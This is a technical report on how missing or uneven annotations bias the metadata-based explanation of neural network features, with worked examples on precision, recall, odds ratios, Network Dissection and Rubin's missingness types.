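# How missing annotations bias the explanation of neural features

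## What does it mean to explain a neural feature with metadata?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One common method uses metadata, meaning labels that already come with the inputs, such as product categories in a shop's catalogue, functions recorded for a gene, or object names on a photograph. A researcher takes one part of the network, finds the inputs that activate it most strongly, and looks for a label that those inputs share. If most carry the label "sandal", the researcher concludes that this part tracks sandals.

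The method takes little effort and works on tens of thousands of network parts, far too many to inspect by hand. But most inputs lack most labels, and those with more labels tend to be popular or heavily studied, so the concept a researcher arrives at may depend partly on which inputs people chose to label.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a neuron or a learned direction in a network. Researchers can measure its activation on each input as a single number, and a higher number means a stronger response.

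Single neurons often make poor features, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them again. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied one to ESM-2, a language model of protein sequences, and they write the reconstruction as

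x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the model's list of numbers for an input, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activation on that input, and b is a constant offset. Training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and having many features active at once.

Suppose a shop's recommendation model represents each product as two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no offset. The model represents a leather sandal as (1.2, 1.6). The first two features could reconstruct this together, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6. The third could reconstruct it alone with an activation of 2, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Because the autoencoder is trained to favour sparse activations, it uses only the third feature, and the sandal's three activations are 0, 0 and 2.

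Real cases differ mainly in size. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained an autoencoder with 50 features on the 20-number product descriptions of a model fitted to Amazon fashion ratings. Simon and Zou expanded each 320-neuron layer of ESM-2 into 10,240 features. Both autoencoders were trained without labels, so their features have numbers but no names. Someone then has to find out what the inputs that activate feature 3 have in common.

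### From activations to a concept

The analyst first has to decide when a feature counts as active, and practice varies a lot. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) counted any activation above zero. Simon and Zou rescaled each feature to between 0 and 1, tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.8, and kept whichever gave the best score for each concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an influential early version of the method for image networks, counted a unit as active only at its top 0.5% of image locations. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied two models of gene activity in single cells and described each feature by the 20 genes with the highest average activation.

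The rule for choosing which inputs to examine can change the explanation. Suppose a feature is strongly active on sandals and weakly active on summer clothes in general. It looks like a sandal feature if we examine only the 20 inputs with the highest activations, but like a summer-clothes feature if we examine every input with an activation above zero.

Next comes the comparison with the recorded concepts. Take an invented catalogue of 200 products, one feature, and the concept "sandal":

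| | Recorded as a sandal | Recorded as not a sandal | Nothing recorded about sandals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Feature inactive | 10 | 70 | 90 |

For the moment, consider only the 100 products with an entry one way or the other. The 15 active sandals are true positives, the 5 active products of other kinds are false positives, and the 10 inactive sandals are false negatives. The standard scores follow from these counts:

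| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of active inputs that have the concept | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of inputs with the concept on which the feature is active | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | Active inputs with the concept, divided by inputs that are active, have the concept, or both | 15/30 = 0.50 |
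| Fold enrichment | Precision divided by the concept's share of all inputs compared | 0.75/0.25 = 3 |

F1 and intersection over union always rank concepts in the same order when they use the same counts, because F1 equals 2u/(1 + u), where u is the intersection over union. Fold enrichment is the only one of the five measures that uses the 70 inactive products of other kinds, so it depends on which inputs the analyst chose to compare against. Unlike precision, it corrects for how common a concept is. If three quarters of the catalogue were sandals, a feature that fired at random would also have a precision of about 0.75, but its fold enrichment would be about 1.

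Researchers adapt these measures to their data. A protein domain can be hundreds of amino acids long, but one of Simon and Zou's features activates on only two positions in a particular kind of domain. Its precision was perfect, but its ordinary recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature activates anywhere in it, which gives this feature a recall of 1.

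The last step is to apply a cutoff. Simon and Zou require an F1 above 0.5 in two separate halves of their data. Kendiukhov uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an overlap at least that large if the 20 genes were drawn at random, and then corrects for the number of tests. Bau and colleagues accept an intersection over union above 0.04. Scores on that scale are low by construction, so the cutoff is less lax than it sounds. For example, a unit that is active on 0.5% of locations can score at most about 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them.

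A feature that passes the cutoff is statistically associated with a set of labels, but it may not respond to the concept itself. Klotz and colleagues tested this by editing only one attribute in a photograph, for example changing a bird's belly from solid to striped. For one common type of autoencoder trained on bird images, larger feature sets matched the labels better up to a point, but the features' response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. So even when labels are complete, which is rare, a good score is weaker evidence than it seems that a feature responds to the concept.

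### Present, absent, and nothing recorded

The third column of the sandal table holds 100 of the 200 products. Each is either a sandal or not, but nobody recorded which.

Researchers who train image classifiers on incomplete labels use a separate symbol for unknown labels. *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2021) uses 1 for a class that is present in an image, −1 for one that is absent and 0 for unknown. Unknown is by far the most common value in large collections. The paper's example, OpenImages, has 9 million training images and 9,600 classes, so labelling it completely would take more than 86 billion labels. The average image has about seven.

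Databases outside machine learning face the same problem. Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, the guide to a widely used database of gene functions, warns that a missing annotation does not imply that a gene lacks the function. The database has an explicit NOT entry for a function that a gene has been shown not to perform, but curators use it only where a reader might have expected the function. The recorded negatives are therefore mostly surprising ones, and they make a poor sample of all the functions that genes lack. Another code, ND, means that curators looked but had found no data supporting a more specific entry as of the date of the annotation (Gene Ontology, 2002), so, like a missing annotation, it does not imply that the gene lacks a function.

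Database researchers have long asked whether a blank means "no". *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland and has no entry for Australian citizenship. The closed-world assumption treats every unlisted statement as false, so it implies that she was not a citizen of Australia, while the open-world assumption leaves the answer unknown. The closed-world assumption works for a company's list of its own employees but poorly for a general encyclopaedic database, because such a database can omit true facts, as the one in the example omits Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

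### Missing records and incomplete records

A blank can arise in two ways. The catalogue may list a product under "women's shoes" without recording whether it is a sandal, or it may have no entry for the product at all. Both products are unannotated inputs for sandals, but the analyst at least knows that the first is a women's shoe.

Survey statisticians routinely distinguish unit nonresponse, where a household returns no questionnaire, from item nonresponse, where it skips some questions. *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis In Educational Assessment Surveys* (2021) represents both in a grid with one row per respondent and one column per question, where 1 marks an answer and 0 marks a missing one. Unit nonresponse fills whole rows with zeros, while item nonresponse scatters zeros across the grid, a pattern the study compares to Swiss cheese.

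Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) explain in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* that the remedies differ too. For a skipped question, statisticians usually impute, filling in a plausible value from other information about the respondent. For a household that never replied, they usually give extra weight to responding households that had a similarly low estimated chance of replying. The reason for this difference also applies to features. An analyst can use a product's existing listing as "women's shoes" to help guess whether it is a sandal, but for a product without any record, the analyst has only information from elsewhere, such as its price or how often people buy it.

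Analysts also create gaps. Before training, Alfasi and colleagues removed products with fewer than five ratings, which helped cut the list from 198,771 to 182,207. A product with four ratings therefore has no activation to explain, and the products lost this way are unpopular by definition. They also removed every category with fewer than 40 products, which reduced the number of categories from 1,051 to 500. This second cut keeps the products but deletes the concepts, so no feature can be named after a small category, even if it tracks that category closely. Both cuts have practical reasons, since sparse data make estimates unstable.

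### Dropping blanks and counting them as negatives

Analysts usually either drop an unannotated input, which statisticians call complete-case analysis, or keep it and count the concept as absent. Ben-Baruch and colleagues call these treatments Ignore and Negative in their work on training classifiers, where the choice determines what the classifier learns. When analysts explain a feature, the same choice determines which cells of the table they use to compute the score.

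The scores in the sandal example came from dropping, which ignores the third column. Counting blanks as negatives adds that column to the second. False positives then rise from 5 to 15 and precision falls from 0.75 to 0.5, but fold enrichment rises from 3 to 4 because sandals now appear to make up an eighth of the catalogue instead of a quarter. Which figures are closer to the truth depends on how many of the unrecorded products are sandals and why nobody recorded them.

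Counting blank annotations as negatives is usually correct because most concepts are absent from most inputs, but it fails for concepts that are common and rarely recorded. In MS-COCO, a fully labelled image collection, a given label is absent about 96% of the time. Ben-Baruch and colleagues found the class "Black" marked on only 1,688 of the 9 million OpenImages pictures, although the colour presumably appears in most of them.

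Simon and Zou found a feature that activates on a single amino acid inside a short protein pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the matching label in Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed database they used, and the exception counted as a false positive. But a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein, so the activation was very probably correct and the Swiss-Prot label was missing.

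Dropping the blanks avoids such errors but fails when a source records only positives, which specialists call positive-unlabelled data. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, point out that a classifier trained on such data, with the blanks ignored, ends up predicting "present" for everything. Feature scores have a similar problem. If the catalogue contained no "not a sandal" entries, dropping the blanks would leave only sandals. Every feature active on at least one of them would then have a precision and a fold enrichment of 1, so we couldn't use either score to tell these features apart.

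An analyst with a positives-only source therefore has to count at least some blanks as negatives, but can leave out others. Bau and colleagues did both by scoring a unit against a concept only on images with at least one label from the same category. An image with no texture label is treated as unknown and left out of the texture scores, while an image labelled "striped" but not "dotted" counts as a negative for "dotted". This is sensible if whoever labelled one texture in an image would have labelled the others too.

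### Unannotated inputs and unexplained features

The word "unannotated" has a second, confusing use in this literature. Kendiukhov reports that 41% to 55% of the features in Geneformer, one of the two single-cell models, are "unannotated", meaning that the test found no recorded gene function over-represented among a feature's top 20 genes. Those genes may still have plenty of annotations. It would be clearer to call such a feature "unexplained", since nobody has assigned a concept to it. An unannotated input, by contrast, has a gap in its database record that existed before anyone trained the network.

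A feature may go unexplained because labels are missing. The vocabulary may include the concept, but too few of the active inputs have an entry for it. Or the vocabulary may lack the concept altogether, in which case, as Klotz and colleagues note, no feature can match it. Simon and Zou describe a feature that activates on a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure for which Swiss-Prot has no annotations. Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the features in Simon and Zou's study. A feature can also go unexplained because the autoencoder has split one concept across several features, none of which scores well alone, or because the feature is noise.

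Telling these causes apart is hard. Kendiukhov found that 95% to 98.5% of the unexplained Geneformer features he examined tend to be active together with explained ones, which might suggest that they carry real biology. He is cautious about this reading because he had sorted each layer's features into only 6 to 12 groups, which cover nearly all of them, so an unexplained feature was almost certain to share a group with an explained one.

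The opposite can also happen, though it gets less attention: a feature can pass every cutoff and receive a name while many of its active inputs have no record for the concept. In the sandal example, 10 of the 30 active products have no such record, so complete-case analysis bases the name only on the other 20.

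## What happens when inputs without annotations are dropped?

Dropping unannotated inputs does no harm if the remaining inputs are representative of those dropped. Often they aren't, because people annotate some kinds of input far more than others. Dropping inputs can then completely change which concept a feature appears to track.

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 inputs. Of these, 800 are obscure and have only concept X, and 200 are popular and have only concept Y. Annotations exist for 10% of the obscure inputs and 90% of the popular ones, and each annotation correctly records which concept the input has.

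| | Concept X | Concept Y |
|---|---|---|
| Active inputs with the concept | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) |
| Annotated active inputs with the concept | 80 | 180 |
| Share after dropping unannotated inputs | 80/260 = 31% | 180/260 = 69% |
| Share when blanks count as negatives | 80/1,000 = 8% | 180/1,000 = 18% |

An analyst who drops the blanks would report a Y feature that sometimes fires on X, when it is actually an X feature that sometimes fires on Y. Counting the blanks as negatives makes both concepts look rare, but Y still looks 2.25 times as common as X. Both methods count the same recorded positives, 80 for X and 180 for Y, and differ only in what they divide by.

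X has four times as many active inputs as Y, so Y outnumbers X among the annotated inputs once coverage of popular inputs is more than four times that of obscure ones, and here it is nine times. A larger sample wouldn't help, because 100,000 active inputs with the same coverage would give the same shares and only make them look more certain. An analyst who knew the two coverage rates could reweight the 260 annotated records. Without those rates, the analyst could put bounds on the answer or label some of the 740 unannotated inputs.

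### How coverage changes precision and recall

Write A for "the feature is active", C for "the concept is present" and R for "the input is annotated for the concept". Precision among annotated inputs is, by the definition of conditional probability,

P(C | A, R) = P(A, C, R) / P(A, R)

The numerator equals P(A) × P(C | A) × P(R | A, C), and the denominator equals P(A) × P(R | A). Cancelling P(A) gives

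P(C | A, R) = P(C | A) × P(R | A, C) / P(R | A)

Observed precision is true precision times the coverage of active inputs that have the concept, divided by the coverage of all active inputs. In the example, 26% of all active inputs are annotated, so observed precision is 0.8 × 0.1/0.26 = 0.31 for X and 0.2 × 0.9/0.26 = 0.69 for Y.

Swapping A and C gives the formula for recall:

P(A | C, R) = P(A | C) × P(R | A, C) / P(R | C)

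Precision is unbiased if, among inputs that activate the feature, those with the concept are as likely to be annotated as those without it. Recall is unbiased if, among inputs with the concept, those that activate the feature are as likely to be annotated as those that don't. Neither condition requires most inputs to be annotated. Records for a random 5% of a catalogue's products give noisy scores without systematic error, but records for 80% can give biased scores if the remaining products are unusual.

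Dropping inputs without annotations can bias precision but not recall, or recall but not precision. Suppose annotators are more likely to record sandals than other shoes, whether or not the feature is active. Precision for "sandal" is then too high, but recall is correct. If instead the feature activates more on popular products, and popular products of every kind are more likely to be annotated, recall is too high and precision may still be correct.

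An analyst can measure P(R | A) by counting how many active inputs have a record. But to measure P(R | A, C), the share of active inputs with the concept that have a record, the analyst would also need to know which active inputs without a record have the concept. The analyst therefore can't calculate the correction from the records alone.

F1 and intersection over union combine both errors. Let r₁₁ be coverage for active inputs with the concept, r₁₀ for active inputs without it, r₀₁ for inactive inputs with it, and r₀₀ for inactive inputs without it. With TP, FP and FN for the true counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, dropping the blanks gives

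observed intersection over union = r₁₁TP / (r₁₁TP + r₁₀FP + r₀₁FN)

This is correct if the three coverages are equal, or if the errors happen to cancel. Coverage of inactive inputs without the concept doesn't matter, because neither score uses them.

### When the odds ratio survives

The odds ratio does use them. It divides the odds that the feature fires on an input with the concept by the odds that it fires on an input without it. If n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀ are the true counts in the four groups, the odds ratio is n₁₁n₀₀/(n₁₀n₀₁). Dropping unannotated inputs multiplies each count by its coverage, so

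observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × r₁₁r₀₀ / (r₁₀r₀₁)

The same formula applies in epidemiology when a study is more likely to include some patients than others. *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations* (Chin, Foxman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to studies of interference between respiratory viruses in people who seek medical care. Suppose each of two viruses makes symptoms ten times as likely. The chance of entering the study might then be 1 for people with both viruses, 0.1 for people with only one and 0.01 for people with neither. Although this selection is very uneven, the multiplying factor is 1 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.1) = 1, so the odds ratio is unbiased. If the chances are instead 1 for people with both viruses, 0.3 for those with only the first, 0.2 for those with only the second and 0.1 for those with neither, the factor is 1.67, and two unrelated viruses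 appear to occur together more often than chance would predict.

The factor equals 1 whenever coverage is the product of two numbers, one that depends only on whether the feature is active and one that depends only on whether the concept is present. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, give this result for regressions that drop incomplete records. It holds even when data are missing not at random, meaning that the chance that a value is missing depends on the value. So annotators can prefer some concepts to others without distorting the odds ratio, as long as the preference is equally strong whether or not the feature is active.

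The X and Y example needs inactive inputs before it has an odds ratio. Add 3,000 with X, all obscure, and 6,000 with Y, all popular:

| | Concept X | Concept Y |
|---|---|---|
| Active, all inputs | 800 | 200 |
| Inactive, all inputs | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Active, annotated | 80 | 180 |
| Inactive, annotated | 300 | 5,400 |

The true odds ratio for X is 800 × 6,000/(200 × 3,000) = 8. Among annotated inputs it is 80 × 5,400/(180 × 300), which is also 8. Y makes up most of the annotated active inputs, but it makes up even more of the annotated inactive ones, and the odds ratio takes this into account. Precision for X still falls from 0.80 to 0.31 and F1 from 0.33 to 0.25. (F1 continues to rank X above Y here, because the feature misses nearly all the Y inputs.)

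The protection is easy to lose. If the true counts stay the same but half of the inactive inputs with each concept are popular, coverage is 50% for both inactive groups, and the factor becomes 0.1 × 0.5/(0.9 × 0.5) = 1/9. The odds ratio for X drops from 8 to 0.89, so the feature appears to have a slight negative association with X. Coverage still depends on popularity alone, but popularity is now associated with the concept only among active inputs.

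Bartlett and colleagues show that adding a third variable, such as popularity, to the regression can remove this kind of bias if the model is otherwise correct. In this example, the model would need separate odds ratios for popular and obscure inputs, because the feature fires only on Y among popular inputs and only on X among obscure ones.

Activation is usually a graded number that the analyst cuts into "active" and "inactive". *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* finds that the odds ratio is biased when the chance of missing data depends on the underlying number. This is because active inputs with the concept may activate the feature more strongly than active inputs without it, and so be annotated at a different rate. For a true odds ratio of 1.5, the bias was very small when missingness depended only weakly on the number, and it grew with the strength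 of that dependence and the amount of missing data. Using the raw activation instead does not avoid the problem, since *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* lists linear regression as generally biased when missingness depends on the outcome.

Dividing the odds ratio by the factor corrects it if the four coverages are known, but they rarely are, so the correction usually rests on assumptions. In *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026) compared COVID-19 deaths among hospital patients using two types of inhaler and observed an odds ratio of 1.07. The corrected ratio was 1.28 when they assumed that, among users of one type, the odds of death were twice as high outside hospital as inside, and 0.81 when they assumed the odds were half as high.

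I still expect the odds ratio to be a useful second score for features, but it can't replace precision, because for a rare concept it can be large even when most inputs that activate the feature lack the concept. It also fails for sources that record only positives, because coverage of inputs without the concept is then zero and the factor is 0/0.

### What counting blanks as negatives does

Under this treatment an active input counts as a true positive only if it has the concept and someone recorded it. The share of such inputs among all active ones is

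recorded precision = P(C, R | A) = P(C | A) × P(R | A, C)

If blanks are counted as negatives instead of dropped, recorded precision is true precision times the chance that an active input that is truly positive has a record. This gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for X and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for Y. Recorded precision can't exceed true precision as long as the records contain no false positives. Recall is the same under both treatments because it is calculated from recorded positives only.

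Coverage, the fraction r of a concept's instances that annotators have recorded, therefore limits how high a feature can score. If coverage is uniform, a perfect feature for the concept has a recorded precision of r, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2r/(1 + r). When r is less than a third, even a perfect feature can't reach an F1 of 0.5, the cutoff that Simon and Zou used for protein features.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) derives these effects and tests them on neurons in vision and language models. The test turns a random half of a concept's positive labels into negatives and checks whether each of 18 scores falls. (The paper treats the concept as a prediction of the activation, so what it calls "precision" is recall as defined earlier in this report, and vice versa.) Averaged across the paper's settings, precision fell for 99% of neurons, and F1 and intersection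 over union fell for 94%. Recall fell for only 46%, about what random fluctuation around an unchanged value would produce.

Oikarinen and colleagues count it as a success when removing labels lowers the score. In their test, the reduced label set represents an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats, and a good score should penalize it. When they replaced the random subsets with real subclasses from a hierarchy of word meanings, the scores behaved much the same. But a low score could then mean either that the concept is too narrow or that it is correct and its annotations are incomplete. Following their advice to use F1 helps protect an analyst against narrow explanations but, if blanks count as negatives, also penalizes explanations whose concepts are poorly annotated.

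### Why the best-scoring concept tends to be well covered

Most automated methods score a feature against many concepts and keep the best. When blanks count as negatives and precision is the score, a wrong concept D beats the right concept C whenever

P(D | A) / P(C | A) > coverage of C / coverage of D

with both coverages measured among active inputs. Suppose every active input has C, but annotators recorded it on only 30% of them. Any concept with 90% coverage then wins if it is present on just over a third of the active inputs. Related concepts often overlap that much, and with a thousand candidates only one of them has to.

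Dropping inputs without annotations changes the comparison between concepts but doesn't make it fair. A concept gains an advantage if, among inputs that activate the feature, those with the concept are more likely to be annotated than those without it. If each concept has its own set of annotated inputs, the analyst is also comparing scores computed on different inputs.

Even if two concepts lose the same share of their positive records, the loss can change which one has the higher intersection over union. For example, a feature might have 100 active inputs. A narrow concept applies to 60 of them and to nothing else, and a broad one applies to 90 of them and to 90 inactive inputs. With complete records, the narrow concept scores 60/100 = 0.60 and the broad one 90/190 = 0.47. If 80% of each concept's positive records are deleted and the blanks are counted as negatives, the narrow concept scores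 12/100 = 0.12 and the broad one 18/118 = 0.15. The broad concept now scores higher because the deletion hides most of its false negatives, which are the inactive inputs it applies to.

### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, the early method for image networks by Bau and colleagues, uses both treatments of blanks at once. Its labels come from Broden, a collection that merges five image datasets. Each dataset covers only some categories of concept:

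| Dataset | Scenes | Objects | Parts | Materials | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pascal-Context | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Pascal-Part | no | no | yes | no | no |
| OpenSurfaces | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Describable Textures Dataset | no | no | no | no | yes |

Only colour names, which were added automatically, cover every image. The number of images per concept also varies widely. Scene concepts have 38 images each on average, while material concepts have 1,703.

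An OpenSurfaces image may show a striped curtain but have no texture labels. The category rule scores a unit for "striped" only on images with some texture label, so it drops this image instead of counting it as "not striped". In the remaining images, every region without the "striped" label counts as a negative.

Broden's sources have dense labels, mostly down to the pixel, so treating the remaining blanks as negatives is much safer here than in a database where contributors add facts one at a time. It is riskiest where two sources use different vocabularies for the same category. Suppose two object datasets each contain 100 images with awnings, but only one has a label for awnings. A unit that fires on exactly these 200 images has 100 true positives and 100 apparent false positives, so its intersection over union, counted over whole images, is 0.5 instead of 1. The category rule doesn't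 help, because images from both datasets have object labels.

Each unit then takes the highest-scoring of 1,197 concepts as its label, although scores from different categories come from different images. In one network trained to recognize scenes, human annotators called a unit a "windows" detector, while the method chose the texture "chequered". The object labels come from ADE and Pascal-Context and the texture labels from a separate dataset, so the two concepts were never scored on the same images. A unit also counts as active in its top 0.5% of locations across all of Broden, and it may be active far more or less often in the images from one source. Bau and colleagues don't explain why the annotators and the method disagreed, and "chequered" may describe the unit well.

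Bau and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on recorded labels. Raters looked at 15 highly activating images per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The analysis covered units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having too few colour and texture concepts. The method's labels therefore did worse than people's, but the check can't show how much of the gap comes from images missing annotations for concepts in Broden and how much from concepts missing from Broden altogether.

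### Gaps from merging and gaps from popularity

Broden has gaps mainly because its creators combined datasets that other groups had built for different purposes. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), which trains a network to recognize many kinds of visual concept at once, starts from the observation that no single image dataset has labels for all of them. Whether an image has a material label depends on its source dataset, not on how famous or often viewed the image is.

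These gaps are easier to handle than gaps from popularity, because the analyst knows which source each image came from. If one source labelled awnings thoroughly, all four coverages are close to 1 within that source, and a score calculated on it alone is nearly right for its images. *Deep Grouping Model for Unified Perceptual Parsing* (2020) similarly evaluates each task only on the datasets that have labels for it. However, the unit may behave differently on other kinds of picture. If a source contains mostly kitchens, its score for "wood" describes how the unit responds to wood in kitchens.

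Restricting the analysis to well-covered inputs doesn't solve the problem when the gaps come from differences in popularity. Coverage rises gradually with the attention an input has received, and databases usually don't record how thoroughly each input was examined. Even the best-covered group may be incomplete, and because it is selected for popularity, it contains the inputs least like the neglected ones. In the X and Y example, keeping only the well-covered popular inputs would leave only Y.

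Merging vocabularies can fill some gaps in the annotations, but it loses distinctions between concepts. *Unified Perceptual Parsing* combined "stone" and "concrete" into "stone" so that labels from different sources could be used together. The best available name for a unit that responds only to concrete is then "stone".

### What later work on image features changed

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the method, kept the category rule and the choice of the top label. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) made a larger change by replacing the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that predicts which concepts are present at each pixel. Every image now has a prediction for each of 1,825 concepts, so no images are dropped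 for missing annotations.

Labelling images with a segmentation model introduces errors. The model's mean intersection over union was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. The formula for recorded precision still applies to concepts the model misses, with its detection rate in place of coverage, but false detections add a further error. The disadvantage therefore shifts from concepts that nobody labelled to concepts that are hard to segment. Testing a unit on a separate labelled dataset can provide some reassurance. One unit matched the model's "airplane" regions with an intersection over union of only 9%, but its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

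*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) went back to human labels but changed the score. Its method, INVERT, needs only labels for whole images. It calculates the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it (AUC). On output neurons of three image classifiers, where the correct class is known, INVERT named the right class 73% to 87% of the time, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection.

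INVERT has no "not recorded" state, so it counts an unlabelled image as a negative. This lowers AUC only slightly when records are missing at random. If a share ε of the images counted as negatives actually have the concept, the measured AUC is (1 − ε) × the true AUC + ε/2, because an unrecorded positive has an even chance of outranking a recorded one. For a concept present in 1% of images with 10% coverage, ε is about 0.9%, so a perfect feature's AUC falls from 1 to 0.995, while its recorded precision would be 0.1.

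If labels are missing selectively, so that only popular examples of a concept have them, AUC mostly measures how the neuron responds to popular examples, and a neuron that responds more strongly to obscure ones will score badly. Because AUC tolerates missing labels, it is also poor at detecting when a concept is too narrow, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Bykov and colleagues found that the highest scores usually went to a single class with few images, and they let users require that a concept apply to a minimum share of the data. But that share counts only labeled positives, so a minimum of 0.2%, one of the settings they tried, would exclude the concept in the last example, which is labeled on only 0.1% of images.

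Several other methods, including *CoSy* (2024), use an image generator to create positive examples of a concept, then compare a neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary images. The generator can produce as many pictures of a neglected concept as of a popular one. But Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these methods usually treat the ordinary images as negatives without checking whether they contain the concept.

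Klotz and colleagues avoid this problem when they test whether a feature responds to an attribute, because they edit images and know exactly what changed. But they still choose which features to test by matching activations to a table of human annotations in which every entry is 0 or 1. If missing labels lead to the wrong match, the edits can show that the chosen feature doesn't respond to the attribute, but they won't reveal which feature should have been matched.

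## When can missing annotations be ignored?

An analyst who knows which inputs are popular can often correct for uneven annotation coverage, even when popular inputs are nine times as likely to be annotated as obscure ones. Correcting for it is much harder if coverage depends on the concept itself. Rubin distinguished these situations in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), and statisticians still classify missing data using types based on that paper.

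### Three types of missingness

As before, A means the feature is active, C means the concept is present, and R means the input is annotated for the concept. Let Z be the input's popularity. The analyst knows A and Z for every input, but knows C only for annotated inputs.

Annotations are missing completely at random if every input has the same chance of having one:

P(R | A, C, Z) = P(R)

This would hold if a shop's staff drew products by lot and checked whether each was a sandal. Annotations are missing at random if the chance varies with things the analyst knows, but not further with the concept:

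P(R | A, C, Z) = P(R | A, Z)

For example, staff might check the best-selling products first, whatever those products are. Annotations are missing not at random if the chance that one is missing still depends on C after the analyst accounts for A and Z. This happens when staff write "sandal" whenever they see one but seldom write "not a sandal" on other products.

The names can mislead, since which labels are missing may depend closely on sales figures even when the labels are "missing at random". "Ignoring" the missingness means only that the analysis doesn't model why values are missing. Rubin showed that a likelihood or Bayesian analysis can do this if the data are missing at random and the parameters of the missingness process are distinct from those of the data. The analysis still has to use what is known about the incomplete cases. Complete-case analysis discards that information, so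 it can be biased even when the missingness is ignorable.

### Coverage that follows popularity

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 products, and staff have checked 10% of the obscure ones and 90% of the popular ones, regardless of what they are:

| Active products | All | Sandals | Annotated | Annotated sandals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 800 | 600 (75%) | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| Popular | 200 | 50 (25%) | 180 | 45 (25%) |
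| Total | 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 260 | 105 (40%) |

Dropping the unannotated products gives a precision of 40% instead of 65%. But the annotated products are representative within each popularity group, so the analyst can correct the estimate by weighting the share of sandals among each group's annotated products by that group's share of all 1,000 products: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Although coverage is strongly linked to popularity, and popularity to the concept, the labels are missing at random given popularity.

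If the analyst doesn't have the sales figures, the same labels are missing not at random. Staff have annotated 105 of the 650 sandals (16%) and 155 of the 350 other products (44%), so coverage depends on the concept when popularity is unknown. The type of missingness therefore depends on what the analyst has measured as well as on how people chose what to label. A poor proxy for popularity, such as one month's sales, will usually remove only part of the bias.

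Biologists sometimes use "not missing at random" more loosely than Rubin's definition allows. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* (Maertens, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes gaps in gene annotation this way because they are concentrated in genes that researchers have studied less. That doesn't follow under Rubin's definition, because a gene's publications can be counted. If that count and other recorded traits explained all the gaps, the annotations would be missing at random given those traits.

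Adjusting for popularity fails when staff are more likely to record one answer than another. Suppose they annotate 50% of the sandals and 10% of the other products, among both obscure and popular products. Sandals then make up 94% of the annotated obscure products and 62.5% of the annotated popular ones. Reweighting the groups gives a precision of 87.5%, only slightly closer to the true 65% than the 90% from dropping the blanks.

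### Missingness graphs

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) represents the causes of missingness as a graph. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra node represents whether a value is missing. In the paper's example, a school knows every student's age and gender but not always whether the student is obese. If some students accidentally lose their questionnaires, no arrow points to the extra node. If rebellious teenagers refuse to report their weight, an arrow runs from age to that node, and the data are missing at random. If obese students are too embarrassed to answer, the arrow runs from obesity, and the data are missing not at random.

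An analyst who has a graph can ask whether a quantity is recoverable, meaning that some method would converge on the right value given enough data. For features, the relevant nodes are popularity, concept, activation and annotation. Curators never see the activations, so it is reasonable to leave out an arrow from activation to annotation.

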